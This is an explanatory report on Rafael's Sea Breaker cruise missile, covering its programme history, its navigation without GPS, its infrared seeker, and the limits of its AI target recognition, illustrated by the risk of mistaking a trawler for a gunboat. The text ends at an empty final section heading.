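# Rafael's Sea Breaker missile and its autonomous targeting

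## What Sea Breaker is and where the programme stands

Sea Breaker is a cruise missile, a small unmanned jet aircraft that carries a warhead on a one-way flight. Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, an Israeli state-owned arms maker, unveiled it on 30 June 2021. It launches from ships or trucks, and Rafael markets it for use against ships and land targets up to 300 km away.

At that distance the crew firing the missile cannot see what it will meet on arrival, so much depends on how the missile picks out its target. Rafael makes two claims about this that are in tension. Its press release, which appeared in Naval News' *Rafael Unveils A New Long Range Guided Missile System, ‘Sea Breaker’*, called the missile autonomous and said that AI enables it to recognise targets. The release also said that a radio link supports "real-time man-in-the-loop decision-making" and that the missile has a mid-flight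 abort. The head of Rafael's naval missile business, whom the company named only as Eli, told reporters that automatic target recognition allows the missile to be "complete autonomous", according to C4ISRNET's *Rafael combines AI and automatic target recognition in new Sea Breaker missile* (2021). He also listed the man in the loop among its selling points.

Both claims can be true of one weapon, but they leave open whether a person decides what the missile hits or can only intervene. C4ISRNET gave the example of a crowded port, where the missile might have to strike a gunboat and spare a trawler of similar shape. If software makes that choice and nobody checks it, a mistake could sink the trawler. Almost everything public about how the missile works comes from Rafael or from reporters it briefed.

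### Published figures

Rafael says the missile is less than 4 m long and weighs under 400 kg, with a 250 lb (113 kg) warhead. Hughes (2021), who covered the unveiling for the defence publisher Janes, gave a slightly lower warhead weight of 107 kg and a diameter of about 350 mm. A turbojet drives the missile at high subsonic speed, somewhat slower than sound. Rafael says a single hit is enough to put a frigate-sized ship out of action.

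Rafael publishes a range of 300 km for Sea Breaker, but the real range may be longer. FlightGlobal called 300 km the "unclassified range". *Rafael Breaks The Ice With First Orders For New Cruise Missile* (Trimble, 2024) reports that Yuval Miller, a Rafael vice-president, said the air-launched version can reach targets beyond 300 km.

Rafael intends Sea Breaker for ships ranging from fast missile boats to frigates. On land, the missile is fired from the launch vehicles of SPYDER, Rafael's mobile air-defence system. Each vehicle carries six canisters, according to the trade site Defense Update. One battery can hold both Sea Breakers and the anti-aircraft missiles that SPYDER normally fires. Using SPYDER makes commercial as well as military sense, since some of the countries that Defense Update thought likely to buy Sea Breaker already operate the system.

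### One flight in outline

Before launch, planners set the missile's route as a series of waypoints. They also set its direction of approach, its angle of impact and the aim point, which is the part of the target it should hit. Rafael says that several missiles can follow coordinated plans and arrive from different sides. At launch, a booster rocket pushes the missile out of its canister, the wings fold out and the jet engine takes over.

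On the way to its target, the missile flies low, just above the waves or along the contours of the ground. Long-range weapons commonly rely on satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. The satellites' signals are faint by the time they reach the earth, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is called GNSS jamming. Rafael says that Sea Breaker can navigate without the signals. It carries a jam-resistant GPS receiver but works out its position mainly by other means, including inertial navigation, which estimates position from the missile's own measured movements, and scene matching, which compares the view from the missile with stored images.

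Sea Breaker's seeker, the sensor in its nose, observes the target area and guides the final approach. It forms an image from heat and emits no signal of its own. Two kinds of software then process this image. Automatic target acquisition (ATA) finds a possible target and starts to track it. Automatic target recognition (ATR) determines what kind of object it is, or whether it is the one the planners intended. A system can be good at ATA and poor at ATR, because detecting a warm shape on cold water is much easier than determining whose ship it is.

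A two-way radio datalink can connect the missile to an operator during flight. "Man-in-the-loop" is Rafael's term for an operator who can use the link to redirect the missile or call off the attack. The term alone does not mean that a person must approve each strike. The link also sends back information that helps the crew assess the damage.

Rafael sells this combination as a "fifth-generation" missile. The label is the company's own, and reporters have heard more than one explanation of it. C4ISRNET was told that it refers to the missile's AI, scene matching and target recognition, together with its electro-optical sensor. Defense Update reported that Rafael considers itself two generations ahead of its competitors and that the technology has evolved over five generations of the company's own missiles, which would make the number a count of Rafael's products rather than an outside rating.

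### The family

Rafael says Sea Breaker derives from Ice Breaker, the version for aircraft and helicopters, although it unveiled Ice Breaker a year later, on 12 July 2022. The order of the unveilings has caused a fair amount of confusion, and Army Recognition's *Israeli Ice Breaker Missile Displayed at Azerbaijan Parade* (2025) treats Ice Breaker as the derivative. Hughes's *Rafael unveils Ice Breaker deep strike missile system* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Ice Breaker was under "a security embargo" in 2021. The embargo seems to have kept the missile secret. In MON's *Mature, Proven Technologies and AI-enabled Capabilities*, which dates from between the two unveilings, an Israeli expert said he would not be surprised to see an air-launched variant one day, apparently unaware that Rafael was already working on one.

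Sea Breaker and Ice Breaker are very nearly the same missile. Choo (2024), in *Rafael's Ice and Sea Breaker readies for production*, found them identical apart from the booster and canister that Sea Breaker needs for launch from the surface. Rafael's description of Ice Breaker, in Naval News' *RAFAEL Unveils Ice Breaker Long Range Air-to-Surface Missile* (2022), repeats Sea Breaker's range and the account of its seeker almost word for word. Information about Ice Breaker's seeker and software therefore probably applies to Sea Breaker too. However, Ice Breaker sales to air forces don't show that anyone has bought Sea Breaker.

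Rafael's executives traced Sea Breaker back to the company's own precision weapons, such as the Spice 250 guided bomb and the Spike NLOS missile. Gabriel, Israel's best-known anti-ship missile, belongs to a different company, Israel Aerospace Industries, so accounts that call Sea Breaker its successor cannot be right in any direct sense.

In November 2026 Rafael added Super Ice to the missile family, a larger weapon with a 1,000 lb warhead that can be launched from air, land or sea (Xinhua, *Israel unveils new long-range cruise missile with 1,000-pound warhead*, 2026). Globes' *Rafael unveils cruise missile with 1,000-lb warhead* (2026) describes it as four times heavier than its predecessor. That ratio fits the warhead, since The Jerusalem Post's *Rafael unveils Super Ice to surprise future wars' enemies* gives Ice Breaker's as 250 lb, but Rafael has not said that the whole missile weighs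 four times as much. Super Ice is still in development, and The Jerusalem Post expects it to enter service around early 2027. It uses the family's existing launch systems and mission-planning equipment, so Sea Breaker is no longer the only member that Rafael offers for ships and ground launchers.

Two agreements could move some production abroad. In February 2025 Bharat Dynamics, an Indian manufacturer, signed a memorandum with Rafael to make Ice Breaker in India (Udoshi and Nair, *Aero India 2025*, 2025). In April the American company General Atomics signed another, for a US-built version called Bullseye. The Pentagon was not buying Bullseye at the time.

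### Orders, tests and deliveries

No public report confirms that Sea Breaker has a customer, has been test-launched from a ship or truck, or has been delivered. The large numbers reported are either totals for the missile family or specific to Ice Breaker.

In 2021 the missile was in an advanced development phase, according to Defense Update, and Rafael was looking for a launch customer. MON reported that a contract with this first buyer would enable the company "to fully develop the missile". The Singapore trade publisher GBP wrote, some time after the unveiling, that a first test was still a year away. Rafael told The Times of Israel that it was marketing Sea Breaker mainly to foreign buyers (*Rafael wins $80m contract to provide naval warfare systems in Southeast Asia*).

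Janes reported that the contract in that headline included Spike NLOS, an older Rafael missile, rather than Sea Breaker. The contract could be mistaken for a Sea Breaker order because a Rafael vice-president spoke of supplying an advanced naval missile with an electro-optical seeker, computer vision and AI, in terms very close to those of the Sea Breaker announcement.

By 2022 both missiles were at readiness level 7 of 9, according to EDR Magazine's *Rafael provides details on its Ice Breaker cruise missile*, which means that a prototype had worked in an operational environment. The first contracts date from about the same time, but Rafael disclosed them only at the Singapore Airshow in February 2024, where reporters got different accounts of what the customers had bought. Choo learned that there were two customers, but Rafael would not say whether they had ordered one type of missile or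 both. Miller told Trimble that both contracts were for Ice Breaker, and Trimble described Sea Breaker as a "concept" for a surface-launched variant. FlightGlobal later reported that a Rafael spokesman at the same show had insisted that the "Sea/Ice Breaker" was "not a concept, but a programme of record", meaning one with official approval and a budget.

Miller's answer deserves the most weight because he is a named executive and addressed the exact point. The spokesman may also have been right, if the missile common to both versions had a budget but the surface-launched version had no buyer yet. Aviation Week's *Rafael Breaks The Ice With First Orders For New Cruise Missile* reports that one of the two governments was a client outside Israel, which suggests that the other was Israel's own.

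The record of testing is just as hard to divide between the two missiles. Valpolini reports in *Singapore Airshow* that Rafael carried out two major tests in 2023 and had begun production by the time of the show, with deliveries to follow in 2025. He treats Ice Breaker and Sea Breaker together and does not specify what Rafael launched, or from where. A company source assured him that this was "a mature missile". At a later arms show in Vietnam, evidently in 2024, another official told GBP that testing and development would run into the second quarter of 2025 and that production for customers would start that year. The two statements may be compatible, since a factory can begin making parts before testing ends, but the missile was less finished than the sales talk in Singapore implied.

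In April 2025, a spokesperson for General Atomics, Rafael's American partner, said that Rafael had orders for about 1,200 missiles from undisclosed customers, with deliveries to begin by the end of the year (*Israeli firm Rafael, General Atomics ink deal to produce ‘Bullseye’ missile stateside*, Breaking Defense, 2025). The spokesperson did not break the total down by type. It is also not quite clear how far testing had got by then. *Navy League 2025* (Rosenberg, 2025) described Ice Breaker as already flight-qualified but not yet in operational use, whereas General Atomics (2025) said it was still scheduling tests for flight qualification.

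The closest to a confirmed sighting of Sea Breaker came in November 2025, when Azerbaijan drove missiles of the family through Baku on trucks for its Victory Day parade. Militarnyi's *Azerbaijan Armed With Israeli Sea Breaker Missiles* (2025) identified the weapon as Sea Breaker, as did Israel National News. Army Recognition identified it as Ice Breaker and noted that no open source records a signed contract for that missile with Azerbaijan. Photographs of the missile's body can't show which version it was, because the two differ only in booster and canister. The trucks are also weak evidence, because the air-launched Ice Breaker would need a vehicle to carry it in a parade too. If the weapon was Sea Breaker, Azerbaijan is probably its first known operator.

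Rafael has not dropped Sea Breaker, which was on the list of products for its stand at the 2026 Singapore Airshow, according to The Jerusalem Post. At a briefing that November, Rafael said that the missile family had six operational users, which it did not name, Globes reported. "Operational" implies that customers have received missiles, so deliveries began at some point after April 2025. But Walla's *ההפתעה למלחמה הבאה באיראן* (2026), a Hebrew report on the same unveiling, attributes the six customers to Ice Breaker, along with more than a billion dollars in sales and a reported use by the Israeli Air Force against Iran. Rafael's press release for Super Ice, carried in Naval News' *Rafael Unveils Super Ice Cruise Missile with 1,000-lb Warhead* (2026), is consistent with this. It says that Ice Breaker "serves customers worldwide" and mentions Sea Breaker only as a member of the range.

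## How it navigates and sees without GPS

Sea Breaker carries a GPS receiver but, according to Rafael, does not depend on it. Rafael's brochure for the air-launched sister missile, *Ice Breaker*, lists "anti-jam GPS" among the navigation equipment and, on the same page, calls the missile "GNSS-independent". Valpolini explains in *Rafael provides more details on its Ice Breaker cruise missile* that the missile can fly a whole mission without the receiver by using inertial navigation and comparing the terrain with stored data. *Rafael expands Ice Breaker missile family with LR variant* (2026) reports that the receiver was still part of the design in November 2026.

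In *New Israeli missile takes sneaky routes to surprise enemies* (Lappin, 2021), a company source called independence from satellites a "core capability". Rafael claims that the missile can complete its flight when satellite signals fail, but not that losing them makes no difference. The company has not published how accurate the missile is with and without them.

### Inertial navigation over the sea

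Over open water the missile relies on inertial navigation, according to Defense Update. The method starts from a known position, speed and heading, which the launching ship or truck can supply. Accelerometers measure every change of speed, and gyroscopes measure every turn. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the missile's speed, and the speeds to get its position. The method uses no outside signal that an enemy could jam.

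Unfortunately the computer adds up the errors too. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a small constant amount b. After a time t, the estimated speed is wrong by b × t and the estimated position by ½ × b × t², so doubling the flight time makes the position error four times as large. Even with a very good accelerometer, wrong by only a hundred-thousandth of the pull of gravity, the error reaches about 50 m after 17 minutes. That is roughly how long a missile flying just below the speed of sound needs to cover 300 km. Gyroscope errors make things worse, because a missile that is slightly wrong about which way is down mistakes part of gravity for movement. (The 50 m is a textbook illustration. Rafael has published nothing about the quality of Sea Breaker's instruments.)

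A recognised landmark can correct the missile's estimate of its position because the landmark's place on the map is fixed. If the missile can identify a particular headland as it passes, it can discard the error it has built up and continue from a good position. The open sea has no such landmarks, because its surface is level and its waves and passing ships move.

When the target is a ship, its movement may be a bigger problem than drift. A warship making 30 knots travels almost 16 km in those 17 minutes, so even a missile with perfect navigation would arrive where the ship used to be. The missile needs either an updated position over the datalink or a seeker that can find the ship on its own.

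### Terrain matching over land

Over land, the missile can use terrain matching to correct the drift in its inertial position estimate. It takes a series of measurements of the ground it is crossing, and its software finds the line on a stored map of ground heights that has the same sequence of rises and dips. This match gives the missile's position. Rafael calls the method TERCOM in its brochure and Defense Update calls it TERPROM, which are two versions of the same idea.

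Terrain matching works poorly over plains and not at all over water, since one flat stretch has the same profile as the next. It also fails if the map is wrong, or if the missile has strayed outside the area the software is searching.

Defense Update says that Sea Breaker uses its infrared sensor for terrain matching. This is odd because systems of this kind normally measure height with a radar altimeter, which sends a radio signal straight down and times the echo. A single infrared image contains no heights. Rafael has not explained this, but the software may work out the shape of the ground from a series of images, or Defense Update may have conflated terrain matching with scene matching, which does use the infrared sensor.

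### Scene matching and the SPICE bombs

Scene matching compares pictures instead of heights. It is the best documented of the missile's methods because Rafael has used it for more than twenty years in SPICE, a family of guided bombs. Rafael's brochure *SPICE* (2019) describes the sequence for the two larger types. Planners assemble the target's coordinates, pictures of it, data on the surrounding ground, and the direction and angle from which the bomb should strike. The bomb can store 100 of these packages, and the pilot picks one before release. The bomb first glides towards the area using inertial navigation and GPS. As it gets close, software compares the live image from the seeker with the stored reference and adjusts the flight path. Once the two match, the bomb locks on to the chosen point and steers for it.

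Coordinates are useful only to a weapon that knows its own position. They can work, Rafael's marketing chief Oron Oriol said in AIN's *Rafael Demonstrates The Pixel Revolution* (2015), "but not if your GPS is being jammed". A bomb that can see the target building among its neighbours can steer by the picture, even if its own position estimate is some way off or the building's recorded coordinates are slightly wrong.

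According to the brochure, the bombs have a 95% probability of acquiring the target, and half should land within 3 m of it. The brochure does not describe the tests behind these figures, which apply to the bombs, not Sea Breaker. Rafael also calls its scene matching "unique", which can only be true of its particular software, since American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing camera images with stored ones in the 1991 Gulf War.

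Scene matching fails when the live view no longer resembles the reference, for instance after snow or heavy bombing, or when the scene has too few distinctive features. Rafael says its SPICE software copes with changes of scenery. The method also takes a lot of preparation. *India's strike on Balakot*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, analysed an Indian air strike in Pakistan in February 2019, reportedly carried out with SPICE 2000 bombs. Satellite images showed three impact sites, all off target in nearly the same direction and by much more than 3 m. It suggested that India had probably skipped image guidance, because that requires detailed models of the target and a large effort to collect pictures, and had used GPS alone with an error in the target's height. ThePrint, an Indian news site, called the analysis flawed and argued that the air force would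 have calibrated its systems and practised. The cause of the misses remains in dispute, but Sea Breaker also needs preparation. Lappin reports that its scene matching relies on "previous programming", so a buyer who wants to do without satellites in flight needs good pictures beforehand.

Combat under jamming has provided some evidence. During the 2026 war with Iran, The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel was using SPICE bombs in Tehran, where GPS jamming was heavy. It said GPS helped during the glide and image matching guided the final approach. The paper also mentioned images from Iran that showed a variant of Ice Breaker. Rafael would not comment on how Israel was using its weapons. The images make it likely that the missile has flown in a jammed area, but they can't show how it navigated or how close it came to its aim point.

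### The infrared seeker

Older anti-ship missiles mostly find their targets by radar. A radar seeker sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure the distance to the target. The pulses pass through fog and cloud far better than infrared does. But a simple radar seeker provides little information about what it has found. The echo's strength depends on the object's size, shape and material, so a big trawler may look much like a small warship. Near a coast, echoes from land and other vessels make the target harder to pick out, and Defense Update says most radars struggle there.

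Sea Breaker's seeker detects the infrared radiation that every object gives off. Warmer surfaces usually give off more, so a funnel or an engine room stands out against a cooler hull and sea. The resulting image shows the ship's outline and the arrangement of parts such as a mast, a gun or a row of cranes, which gives far more information about the type of ship than a single radar echo. The missile must be fairly close to pick up this detail, because a distant ship fills at most a few pixels. The image also doesn't measure distance directly.

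The other advantage of a passive seeker is surprise. Warships carry receivers that detect the pulses of a radar seeker, so a radar-guided missile can reveal itself when it searches for its target. Rafael told reporters at the unveiling that radar seekers "alert an enemy", according to C4ISRNET. Sea Breaker's seeker emits no pulses for those receivers to detect, which Defense Update calls a "silent attack" mode. The missile is not completely silent, however, because its two-way datalink transmits when it sends information back to the crew.

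### "All weather"

Rafael (2021) announced that Sea Breaker has "full operational capability in GNSS-denied arenas, in all weather conditions". This is a bold claim for a missile that relies on infrared imaging, because water droplets in cloud, fog and rain absorb and scatter infrared radiation, and water vapour absorbs some of it even when the air looks clear. Infrared images also depend on differences in temperature, which shrink when the sun has warmed everything evenly or when objects and their background cool to the same level after dark.

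The best public evidence on the problem is old. After the 1991 Gulf War, pilots told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that clouds, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their infrared systems. Some could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck. GAO later found that sensors billed as all-weather worked less well than the Pentagon had reported, or not at all, at greater heights or in cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity. A US Air Force history in the GulfLINK (1996) archive records that very humid air also degraded infrared systems at coastal training ranges along the Indian Ocean in late 1990. This matters for Sea Breaker because Defense Update expected its likely buyers to be countries around the South China Sea, where the air is humid for much of the year.

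Detectors and image processing have improved greatly since then. Sea Breaker also has an advantage over those pilots because it flies low, often beneath cloud that an aircraft would have to look through. But fog and heavy rain extend down to the surface, and better software cannot recover detail that they block from the detector.

According to Defense Update, Rafael says that earlier infrared missiles performed poorly in bad weather, but that Sea Breaker combines inertial navigation, infrared imaging, terrain matching and scene matching. Rafael's own brochure and several independent reporters list much the same combination. Inertial navigation works in any weather, as does terrain matching if it uses a radar altimeter, so the missile can quite plausibly reach the right area in thick fog.

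On the final approach, fog would hamper both scene matching and the search for a target, because both use the same infrared seeker. Rafael's published descriptions mention no second sensor that could take over. The missile could in principle still fly to the stored coordinates of a building, but this would not work against a moving ship. Defense Update says machine learning helps the software separate targets from noise in bad weather, but Rafael has released no test results showing how much it helps or in what visibility.

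Rafael's claims about weather have also grown bolder over the years. In its SPICE brochure, the company promises operation in "adverse weather", but in its Ice Breaker brochure and its Super Ice release, carried by Naval News, it says "all-weather". "Adverse weather" is easier to believe because it leaves room for conditions that are too bad.

### "ECM immune"

The 2021 release also calls the missile "ECM immune and jam-resilient". Electronic countermeasures (ECM) are the signals and decoys a defender uses to mislead a weapon or its operator. Shephard Media's *Rafael proclaims ‘ECM-immune’ sea-skimming missile* rightly kept the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to the company, because the claim is stronger for some countermeasures than for others.

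Sea Breaker's seeker does not use radar, so it is immune to radar jamming and to chaff, the clouds of reflective strips that create false radar echoes. False satellite signals are less of a threat to it than to a missile that relies on GPS alone, because it can check its position by other means. How much less depends on how its software weighs GPS against those other sources, which Rafael has not disclosed.

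Defense Update also lists smoke and flares among the countermeasures that do not work. An imaging seeker has a fair chance of telling a flare, which is a hot point of light, from the shape of a ship. The claim about smoke is harder to accept without test data, given what pilots told GAO about smoke and infrared sensors. But Defense Update describes the missile as immune to "the majority" of conventional countermeasures, which is a more modest claim than Rafael's.

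The datalink can also fail or be jammed, like any radio connection. "Jam-resilient" means that it resists jamming, not that it is immune. The missile navigates and homes by itself, so losing the link would not stop it, but the operator could no longer redirect it or call it off.

### Finding a place and recognising an object

In the original SPICE bombs, scene matching was used only to find a place. A person had already picked the building, and the software located it in the live image. Janes describes the technology as meant for "fixed targets". The software did not check what the building was or who was inside, so the bomb would hit the same spot even if the occupants had moved out the week before.

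A ship in open water has no fixed surroundings for the missile to match. To attack one without an operator's help, the missile's software has to classify a warm shape in view as the right kind of target. At this step, the software begins to affect the choice of target.

Rafael uses "scene matching" to cover both lining up a stored picture of a street and classifying an unfamiliar vehicle. Its 2021 release says that scene matching based on deep learning (software that learns from large numbers of examples) enables both target acquisition and target recognition. Gideon Weiss, a Rafael vice-president, used the term similarly when he presented the Spice 250, a newer and smaller bomb meant mainly for moving targets. "By scene matching it can make out a target with no human involvement," he said in FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence*.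 The release also calls the technology "combat-proven". SPICE's long service supports that for fixed targets on land, but it is not evidence that Sea Breaker can tell a gunboat from a trawler.

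## How it finds and recognises a target

Rafael uses the term "AI" for several tasks. To hit a ship, the software has to detect an object, classify it, match it to a target profile (the stored description of what the missile should attack), find the aim point and track the object until impact. Rafael describes these steps most fully for a different weapon, the Spice 250 guided bomb.

### From detection to tracking

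Detection establishes only that something is there, which could be a ship, a patch of sun glint or a small rock. Rafael calls this step ATA, but it has also used the term more narrowly. Hughes reports in *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* that ATA on the SPICE bombs means scene matching against a fixed target. Rafael vice-president Weiss told him that newer software for the SPICE 250 was "two leaps beyond ATA". So when Rafael lists ATA among Sea Breaker's features, it could mean finding a known building, finding an unknown ship, or both.

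Classification gives the object a label, such as fishing vessel or missile boat. Lappin reports that if a crew fires Sea Breaker at a "crowded" area of military and civilian ships, the missile classifies them as it approaches. The image improves as the missile gets closer, because halving the distance to a ship roughly quadruples the number of pixels the ship fills. But the missile also has less time to use the extra detail, since a missile near the speed of sound covers a kilometre in under four seconds. Rafael has not said how close the missile must be before its software can tell one type of ship from another.

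Lappin also reports that the missile can tell enemy targets from civilian ones, but an infrared image shows only a ship's shape and heat. Correctly identifying the type of ship does not establish whose it is, because two rival navies may operate the same class of patrol boat. A fishing boat may also have weapons below deck. The missile's operators would have to use other sources to determine a ship's nationality and whether it carries hidden weapons.

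Matching compares the object with the target profile. Rafael described the procedure for the Spice 250 in a statement published in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019). The pilot selects a type of target during the flight and assigns a target to each bomb. The bombs use inertial navigation to reach the area, then switch to ATR to detect and recognise their targets. They home in by themselves or with a person's help.

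C4ISRNET reported in 2019 that the bomb's software works from 3D models that the user loads in advance. In an attack on a convoy, it separates target vehicles from others that it has "learned" to ignore. Weiss said the algorithm was "indifferent to the actual data fed to it", but that recognition was more robust when the data better represented the real target. A buyer with poor models of an enemy's ships should therefore expect poor recognition, even with a good algorithm.

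Sea Breaker may well work in a similar way, since Rafael's executives named the Spice 250 as one of the weapons it derives from. The company has not explained how a buyer defines a target ship's profile, or whether a profile covers one vessel or a whole class. If the profile is broad, several ships in the area could match it, and something other than the profile would have to determine which one the missile hits.

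People choose the aim point, at least in the cases Rafael has described. A company source told Lappin that the attacker can choose to hit a missile launcher or the ship's bridge, or to "deliver a warning" by striking where the damage would not sink the ship. Rafael also says that one hit can put a frigate out of action, so such a warning presumably suits only large ships. The software still has to find the chosen spot on a moving ship, possibly from an unexpected angle.

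Tracking means following the same object from one image to the next while both the missile and the ship move. If two ships cross, or one passes behind another, a tracker can start following the wrong one. A missile that first recognised the right ship may therefore hit another if its software does not keep checking the target. Rafael has not said whether Sea Breaker's software keeps checking.

### The gunboat and the trawler

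The example of the gunboat and the similar-looking trawler seems to have come from C4ISRNET's reporter, who did not attribute it to Rafael or describe a test. Egozi's *AI-Enhanced Sea Breaker Missile Brings Autonomous Precision Strike to GNSS-Denied Seas* presents much the same example as something the missile can already do, but it doesn't cite a test either.

A crowded port is hard for recognition software because moored ships overlap in the image and warm buildings stand behind them. A moored ship stays in place, though, and planners may have a recent picture of the berth. The background is simpler on the open sea, but the missile has to find the ship first.

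A ship is harder to find when its reported position is older. A missile flying at an assumed 270 m/s, close to the speed The Jerusalem Post gives for Ice Breaker, would take about 18.5 minutes to cover 300 km. A ship making 20 knots can move about 11 km in that time.

If nobody knows which way the ship is heading, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 410 km². If its last known position was already ten minutes old at launch, the circle grows to about 970 km². The missile may have to search the whole area, and the software could mistake any other vessel there for the target.

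A second illustration shows how quickly such mistakes add up. Suppose the area contains one gunboat and 20 trawlers, and the software examines all of them. It accepts the gunboat as a match 95% of the time and each trawler 1% of the time. On average it makes 0.95 correct acceptances and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong ones, so the share of acceptances that are wrong is

0.2 ÷ (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 17%.

If the software instead accepts each trawler 5% of the time, it makes 1 wrong acceptance on average, and about half of its acceptances are wrong (1 ÷ 1.95). Its maker could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the software would be right about each ship 95% of the time.

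The chance of hitting a trawler differs from the share of wrong acceptances because it depends on what the missile does after accepting a ship. If the missile examined the ships in random order and attacked the first one it accepted, it would hit a trawler in about 10% of attacks at the lower error rate and 39% at the higher one. If the gunboat had already left, every acceptance would be wrong, and the chance of accepting at least one of the 20 trawlers would be 18% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one.

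All these figures rest on the assumption that the software's errors are independent. But trawlers of the same design look alike, so software that mistakes one for a gunboat will probably make the same mistake with its sister ships.

### What Rafael has not disclosed

Rafael has not published either of the two error rates needed for this calculation. It has also not said which ships the software was trained on, in which seas and weather, or how many of the training images were real rather than simulated.

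The confidence threshold is also unknown. Recognition software typically scores how well each object fits the target profile, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. Raising it makes the missile less likely to hit a trawler by mistake but more likely to miss a gunboat. For the Spice 250, Weiss told C4ISRNET that it was up to users "how to define target recognition probabilities". If the same is true of Sea Breaker, its error rates will differ from navy to navy, although Rafael could still publish test results for a range of settings.

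It is also unclear what happens when no object matches. The missile might keep searching until its fuel runs out, fly to a stored position, ditch in the sea or attack the next best candidate. When C4ISRNET asked whether the Spice 250 would pick a second target if it could not find the first, Weiss said this was a matter of "user-defined policies and rules of engagement". The site added that Rafael might eventually offer automatic selection of a secondary target if enough customers wanted it, which implies that the bomb could not do this in 2019.

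Two years later, Rafael told C4ISRNET that Sea Breaker can switch to a different target at the homing stage. C4ISRNET did not specify whether the software or an operator makes the switch. An operator seems more likely, because a company source told Lappin that a person in the loop can "change the target". But Rafael has not ruled out an automatic switch.

### Recognition in unfamiliar scenes

The recent public studies below give some idea of how recognition software performs when a scene differs from its training images. None of them tested Rafael's software, which may use other methods and much better data.

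Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained software to find vehicles using three collections of infrared drone images, then tested it on two collections not used in training. Its mean average precision was 50.8 on the collection that resembled the training images, but only 25.6 on the other. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the software finds objects and places them accurately without false alarms, so it should not be read as the percentage of correct answers.

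The drones in the harder collection flew at 5 to 20 m, much lower than the drones that took the training images. Vehicles therefore looked larger, but the software still did worse, apparently because the viewpoint and scenes were unfamiliar.

Eker and colleagues then used generative AI to turn colour photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared images, which they added to the training data. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4, still below those achieved with real infrared images from the same settings. A colour photograph cannot show how hot an engine is, for instance. Navies may face a similar problem, since photographing a rival's warship is easier than recording its heat from every side, with the engines both running and cold.

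Military images pose the same difficulty. In May 2026, researchers from several European defence laboratories and companies, including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, presented a test of publicly available detection models on 3,316 video frames recorded in France and Norway. The frames are not public, so the models could not have seen them in training. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best model only approached an average precision of 30%.

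Extra training on civilian drone images improved the results for frames filmed from the air but worsened them for frames filmed from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on images from the intended setting is "still crucial". A missile maker with its own recordings should get better results than these models did. But the test was easier than Sea Breaker's task in one respect. Tanks and civilian cars counted as a single class, "vehicle", so the models did not have to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

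Public tests on ships have a similar gap. The thermal-imaging contest described in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) used 1,258 images from German, British and Dutch waters, with only two labels, "vessel" and "navigational object", so it did not test whether software could distinguish a gunboat from a trawler.

*Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026) introduces a collection that does separate types of ship, but all four are civilian: cargo ships, fishing boats, sand dredgers and speedboats. Its description of fishing boats is still relevant to the trawler. They give off little heat compared with their surroundings, and their orientation changes drastically, so the same boat can have quite different outlines from one moment to the next.

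*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers working on small infrared targets mostly train and test their software on the same collection of images, which may exaggerate how well it works. When Pang, Zhao and colleagues tested software on collections it had not been trained on, its abilities carried over only to a limited extent. If Rafael ever publishes a recognition rate for Sea Breaker, readers would need to know whether the test included ships and waters absent from the training data.

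### Ice Breaker over Iran

Combat could provide better evidence than any of these studies, and Sea Breaker's sister missile, Ice Breaker, has probably been used in combat. *Israeli Rampage and Ice Breaker missiles wreak havoc in Iran* (Globes, 5 March 2026) reported that Ice Breaker was among the weapons documented in Iran. Globes called the missile clearly effective but did not give a hit rate or identify what it had struck.

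More detail emerged in November, when Rafael unveiled Super Ice. Israel National News' *Rafael unveils Super Ice cruise missile amid Iran tensions* (2026) reported that missiles of the Ice Breaker series took part in "the covert opening strikes on Iran", when Israel did not yet control Iran's skies and its air force needed to hit distant targets from outside Iranian airspace. The outlet attributed this to "the information released" and did not specify whether it meant the 2026 campaign or the June 2025 one.

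Together with the images from Iran, these reports make it very likely that Israel has fired Ice Breaker in combat. They are much weaker evidence of target recognition, because a missile can hit a fixed site by scene matching alone. None of the reports describes a hit on a mobile launcher that had moved since the planners last saw it, which would be better evidence, or an attack on one ship among several, which would be better still.

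In its November release on Super Ice, carried by Naval News, Rafael promoted "high-accuracy image-matching technology" but did not mention AI or automatic target recognition. Globes reported from Rafael's briefing that image matching lets the missile recognise "the target environment", and that Ice Breaker already had similar homing capabilities. This wording fits finding a place better than identifying a ship. Rafael presents Super Ice mainly as a weapon against strategic sites, many of which do not move, so the omission does not mean that recognition failed over Iran. But the company has not publicly claimed a combat success for automatic target recognition, the ability that matters most in the trawler case.

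### The reported AI upgrade

Egozi reports that Rafael has "upgraded" Sea Breaker with advanced AI to improve target recognition. If true, this would make the company's 2021 statements out of date. The article is undated; it was online by late April 2026 but may be considerably older.

Egozi's description of the improved Sea Breaker contains little that is new. He says the AI uses "deep learning and big data-based scene-matching" to support automatic target acquisition (ATA) and automatic target recognition (ATR), which is almost exactly how Rafael described the missile in its 2021 release, carried by Naval News. The range, the warhead and the claim about frigate-sized ships are also the same. Egozi identifies no feature that the 2021 missile lacked and cites no test of the improved version.

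The same outlet, Autonomy Global, ran a similar headline about another Rafael weapon. *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach* describes a longer-range version of the SPICE 250 bomb, but according to the article, this version keeps the target recognition of the original, which Rafael announced in 2019. The Sea Breaker "upgrade" is therefore most likely the 2021 product description under a new headline. Rafael may well have improved the software since then, but Egozi's article is not good evidence of that.

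## Who selects the target: the operator or the missile

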